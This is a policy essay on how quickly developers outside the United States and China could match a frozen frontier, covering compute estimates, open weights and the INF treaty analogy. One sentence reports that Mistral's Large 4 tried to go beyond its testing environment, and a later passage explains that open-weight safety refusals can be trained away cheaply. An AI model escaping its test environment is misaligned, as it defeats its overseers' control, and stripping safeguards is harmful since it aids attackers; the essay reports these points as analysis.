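Any pressure on other countries has to work before a company in one of them trains a model as capable as the last ones American and Chinese companies built before stopping. After that, a cap that binds only the United States and China no longer keeps that capability out of the world, although both countries still give up what they would have gained without it.

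### Where the count of models comes from

The most quoted measure of how far other countries trail the United States and China is the number of notable AI models released in 2025. The revised edition of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 59 American, 35 Chinese and 8 South Korean models, based on Epoch AI's list as it stood on 22 April 2026. The first edition, published nine days earlier, had 50, 30 and 5.

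The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* explains part of the change. South Korea's science ministry asked Stanford to review Korean models from 2025 again, and Stanford agreed to raise the count. Five of the eight models came from a national project that the ministry runs. The request doesn't explain why the American and Chinese counts also rose. But Epoch chooses the models by hand, so the list may favour countries that tell it about their work.

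South Korea is clearly third by this count, but its eight modest models aren't equivalent to one frontier model. The count also doesn't show how long anyone would need to catch up, which is better judged by looking at each developer individually.

### The nearest third developers

**France.** Mistral released a preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, in October 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave it 38 points and ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, led by Xiaomi's with 46. On 29 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral had since trained the model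 for three more weeks and published the weights.

Mistral says those three weeks raised the model's score on a test of command-line work by 13 percentage points, to 41%. It also published blind comparisons in which graders preferred Large 4's code to that of three leading Chinese open models. The graders preferred Large 4 to Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's best models, only 22% of the time.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. The chips are American, though Mistral stresses that it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure. VentureBeat reports that the company has a 40-megawatt site south of Paris and plans 200 megawatts by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, so the existing site is less than 0.2% of the total. Mistral also depends a little on China.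 Since August it has offered customers GLM 5.3, a model from Z.ai in Beijing, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

South Korea's government is paying for a contest to build a national AI model. Five teams started in 2025, and two dropped out in January 2026, including Naver Cloud, which had faced allegations that it used foreign technology (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026)). In August the government kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage in the contest and raised its support from 768 to about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

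It also eliminated the start-up Motif, whose model was the best of the four still competing. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, tenth in the world. The judges gave more weight to practical use and to the effect on Korean industry. So the programme, at least in its present form, is not trying to reach the frontier as fast as possible. That may change. OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the ministry is planning new support for a top-tier model. The vice-minister in charge gave other countries' export controls as one reason.

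Motif 3 scored 47 and Large 4 scored 38, but on different versions of the index, so the scores don't show that the Korean model is better. In August, Artificial Analysis called South Korea the "clear third" in AI (Money Today (2026)), and in October it ranked a French model first among those from outside the United States and China. Mistral may have overtaken the Korean developers, or the newer tests may suit its model better.

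Japan's Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, which is seven times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4, and Rubin is a newer generation. But Brookings says the project, whose participants include Sony and Honda, is building models for robots and factories, so an index of general model capability would be a poor test of its progress. In August, Epoch's list of notable models for 2026 included American, Chinese and Korean models but no Japanese ones.

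**The Gulf.** The Gulf states have money, energy and access to many more chips, on terms set by the United States. In November 2025 Washington authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42 is also building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, so it adds little to local developers' capacity to train models. K2 Think, the best-known Emirati model of 2025, was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, though its developers later switched to their own base model.

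**Canada.** Cohere sells models to businesses and designs them to run cheaply. Command A, released in March 2025, needs only two chips. In 2024, the Canadian government promised up to C$240 million for Cohere's computing, most of it for a data centre that CoreWeave, an American company, would run. South Korea's ministry said in August that all four of its contestants, which scored 31 or more on the index, were ahead of the main Canadian models.

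| Developer | Chips | Latest measured result | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3,800 Grace Blackwell for its latest model | 38, against 46 for the best Chinese open model | Nvidia; offers a Chinese model to customers |
| South Korean project | About 1,000 B200 from the government | 47 in August, against 63 for the leader | Nvidia |
| Noetra | About 27,500 Rubin planned | Not comparable, since it builds models for robots | Nvidia |
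| G42 and Humain | Up to 70,000 GB300 approved | Well behind the leaders | American licences; early use of a Chinese model |
| Cohere | Rented | Behind the four Korean models in August | American chips and cloud companies |

None of these developers could expand much without Nvidia, and none has a model close to the best American ones. They differ far more in compute than in results.

### The arithmetic of catching up

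Suppose the United States and China stop at some level of capability, and a third developer has a tenth of the compute needed to reach it. The developer can get more chips or wait for better algorithms to reduce the amount it needs. If algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of *g* each year, and the developer is short by a factor of *R*, the wait in years is

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

A common estimate puts *g* at about three. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the needed compute would wait 2.1 years, and one with a hundredth would wait 4.2 years. If *g* were six, perhaps because AI systems did much of the research, the waits would fall to 1.3 and 2.6 years.

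The first row of the table below gives these results, which assume that the developer's compute stays constant. In the second row, the developer's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which world AI compute has grown since 2022. In the third, nobody sells the developer any more chips, and a fifth of its chips fail each year.

| The developer's supply of chips | A tenth, threefold progress | A hundredth, threefold | A tenth, sixfold | A hundredth, sixfold |
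|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Cut off, with breakdowns | 2.6 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

Cutting off a developer's supply of chips doesn't stop it from catching up, but makes it take about two and a half times as long if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about twice as long if they improve sixfold. Most of the delay comes from keeping the developer from adding chips, because breakdowns among the chips it already has add only months in most cases.

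Real developers can be placed in the table by assuming that the leaders stopped at a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. A Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, or about 10^15 operations a second in practice. In 90 days, Mistral's 3,800 chips could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventeenth of what it would need. If progress cut the compute needed threefold each year, Mistral would wait about 2.6 years with no new chips. A developer with the 1,000 chips that Seoul is providing would wait about 3.8 years.

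Noetra's cluster would do at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, even if its newer chips were no faster than Mistral's. That is a little less than half the compute Grok 4 took, so Noetra would have to wait about nine months to catch up. Noetra is not trying to build such a model, but a government that wanted one could redirect the chips. The newest American models probably took more compute than Grok 4, which would make all these waits longer. The waits are roughly in line with MIRI's guess of a couple of years.

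### Whether outsiders could keep up the pace

The formula favours the third developer. It assumes that the developer starts with the leaders' best methods, has data as good as theirs and uses its whole cluster for one training run. It also assumes that each improvement helps as much at the developer's scale as at the leaders', though some methods may help only with very large models.

The assumption most open to doubt is that algorithms outside the two countries would keep improving at the same rate after the leaders stopped publishing. If they improved half as fast, every wait in the first row would double, and Mistral would need about five years instead of 2.6.

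The leading American companies already publish little. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, data sizes or training times of several of their largest models, and that 81 of 102 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code. If both countries promised to stop publishing, developers elsewhere would probably lose more from the change in China, which produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

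Small teams can sometimes build capable models without the leaders' resources. Olmo 3.1 Think, from the American nonprofit Ai2, has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, but Stanford HAI says it achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection of its training data. On one mathematics competition, however, Stanford HAI gives Olmo 3 a score of 78%, against 93% for Grok 4. Results described as "comparable" can therefore differ by a fairly wide margin, and matching a leader on some tests is easier than matching it in general.

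The Korean scores suggest a much shorter wait than the formula does. In January 2026 the best Korean model had 32 points and the world's best, GPT-5.2, had 51. By August the figures were 47 and 63, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. The gap shrank by only three points because the leaders gained 12 while the Koreans gained 15. If the leaders had stopped in January, the Koreans would have been four points behind by August and, at the same pace, would have caught up about nine months after January.

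This estimate is probably too short. It assumes that the index measured the same thing in both months and that the last few points are as easy to gain as the first. It also reflects whatever the Korean teams learned from models that others released in the meantime. A follower can copy methods from published weights or train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Both would be harder under a cap, but still possible. MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, so a follower could keep learning from them until it reached the level at which the leaders had stopped.

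A freeze on training that allowed research and publishing to continue might therefore last well under two years. If it also stopped laboratories from publishing and cut off the supply of chips, it might last five years or more.

If the leaders stopped sharing their work, they could also encourage competitors. Brookings points out that cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model from scratch. That case would be stronger if China stopped releasing them, and the buyers would include governments that don't want to rent American models. Mistral also seems unlikely to stop voluntarily. When American executives warned in September that AI could threaten humanity's survival, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called such arguments self-serving, according to Cybernews. Mistral's vice-president of science said that Large 4 had tried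 to go beyond its testing environment, as he had expected, and that the company had prevented it.

Withholding chips would work best against computing capacity that hasn't been built yet, such as Noetra's cluster and Mistral's next data centres. South Korea would be a difficult target because SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the memory in Nvidia's chips, which the country could withhold in response. Upstage is also working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. Mistral has ties to the chip supply chain too, since ASML and Samsung are investors. The developers nearest the frontier outside the United States and China are therefore tied to some of the companies whose cooperation a chip embargo would require.

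### Weights that anyone can download

Criminal and terrorist groups can catch up by waiting for someone to publish a capable model, which would immediately put them almost level with the publisher. Few of them have the engineers to train their own, and sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach even 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed above. A third developer with a policy of open weights therefore shortens the time everyone else needs to catch up, as well as its own.

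Hardware is not much of an obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so sixteen hold 1,280, which is enough to run Large 4 or Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored. GLM-5.3-Flash, which scores higher than the Large 4 preview, has 320 billion parameters and would fit on four or five chips.

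Built-in safeguards also do little once a model's weights are public. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in its cyber tests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further so that it refuses less. Such training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. Large 4 uses around 50 billion of its parameters at a time, so training on a billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the amount at which the draft treaty requires approval.

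Open models may already be as useful as closed ones for cyber work. Tom's Hardware reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56 points on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, tying the best closed model listed. GPT-6 Astra scored 33 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 29, largely because they declined some of the tasks. Astra is probably more capable than MiMo, since it scored 37% to MiMo's 26% on one of the index's three tests. But an attacker whom Astra refuses can use MiMo instead. The index measures how well models find and repair software flaws, and attackers also need to find flaws.

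A deal between Washington and Beijing can't recall what is already public, but it could affect future releases, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In the October comparison by Tom's Hardware, the five models ahead of Large 4 came from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. If both governments had banned new releases that month, the best new models would have come from France or South Korea and, judging by scores at the time, would have been somewhat weaker than the Chinese models already available.

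So the ban would keep publicly available AI at roughly the same level until Mistral or a Korean company surpassed it. This could take months, since Mistral's Large 4 was eight points behind the best Chinese open model in early October and improved noticeably in three weeks. The ban would work for much longer on a capability that only the best closed models had, as long as no third developer was close to matching it. Two governments may therefore be enough to achieve this goal for some of the most dangerous capabilities, but may already be too few for the rest.

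China would give up a valuable market if it agreed to ban open weights. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Axios, compares China's open models with Huawei's strategy of selling cheap telecoms equipment abroad. Saif Khan, another former official, expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open models after Washington's sudden restrictions on Anthropic. The leading American companies would lose little from a ban because they mostly keep their weights private, so China might reasonably ask for chips in return.

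The two governments could agree on steps with fewer drawbacks, such as requiring companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it and to warn the makers of vulnerable software first. Mistral gave security experts and government authorities a less restricted version of Large 4 before it released the weights, so even an open developer can do this. Hugging Face, where Mistral published the weights, is an American platform, so Washington could order it to remove a file. That would deter casual users, but anyone who had already downloaded the file could pass it on.

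### The missile treaty that left China out

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a limit on weapons that other countries remained free to build. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they gave up all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. China was not a party to the treaty and built a large force of such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the head of US Pacific Command, told Congress that about 95% of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it.

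The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019. Its formal reason was a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which it said had flown farther than 500 kilometres. It first made this accusation publicly in 2014. Russia denied it, gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres and accused the United States of violations of its own. NATO governments supported the American finding.

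There is also evidence that China influenced the US decision to leave the INF Treaty. When Donald Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he said the United States would develop the banned weapons unless both Russia and China agreed to stop. The day after the treaty ended, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put new missiles in Asia, preferably within months. The US military tested a previously banned type of missile about two weeks later.

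The Russian violation still seems to be the main cause. China had been building its missiles for many years while the United States stayed in the treaty, and the Obama administration spent its last years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. Without Russia's 9M729 missile, Trump would have had a much weaker case for leaving, and the European allies would have resisted. China's missiles probably explain why Washington made less effort to save the treaty than it might have.

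The two causes are also hard to separate, because missiles in countries outside the treaty had worried Russia too. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that other countries could build weapons that Russia couldn't, and suggested that Russia might leave the treaty. That October, Russia and the United States jointly invited every country to accept the same ban, and none did. According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing the 9M729 in 2008. If Putin's complaint was sincere, other countries' missiles helped cause the Russian violation as well as the American withdrawal.

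Even so, the treaty was in force for 31 years. It made Western Europeans safer regardless of what China built, because China's missiles did not threaten them. A cap meant to stop anyone from developing a capability cannot partly succeed in this way, and developers in other countries could undo it in a few years.

Such a cap might also end before anyone caught up. If a French or Korean company were a year from reaching the capped level, American and Chinese generals would have a good argument for secretly resuming work, and each government would know that the other was hearing the same argument. The waits in the table are therefore closer to an upper limit on how long a two-party cap would last than to a forecast.
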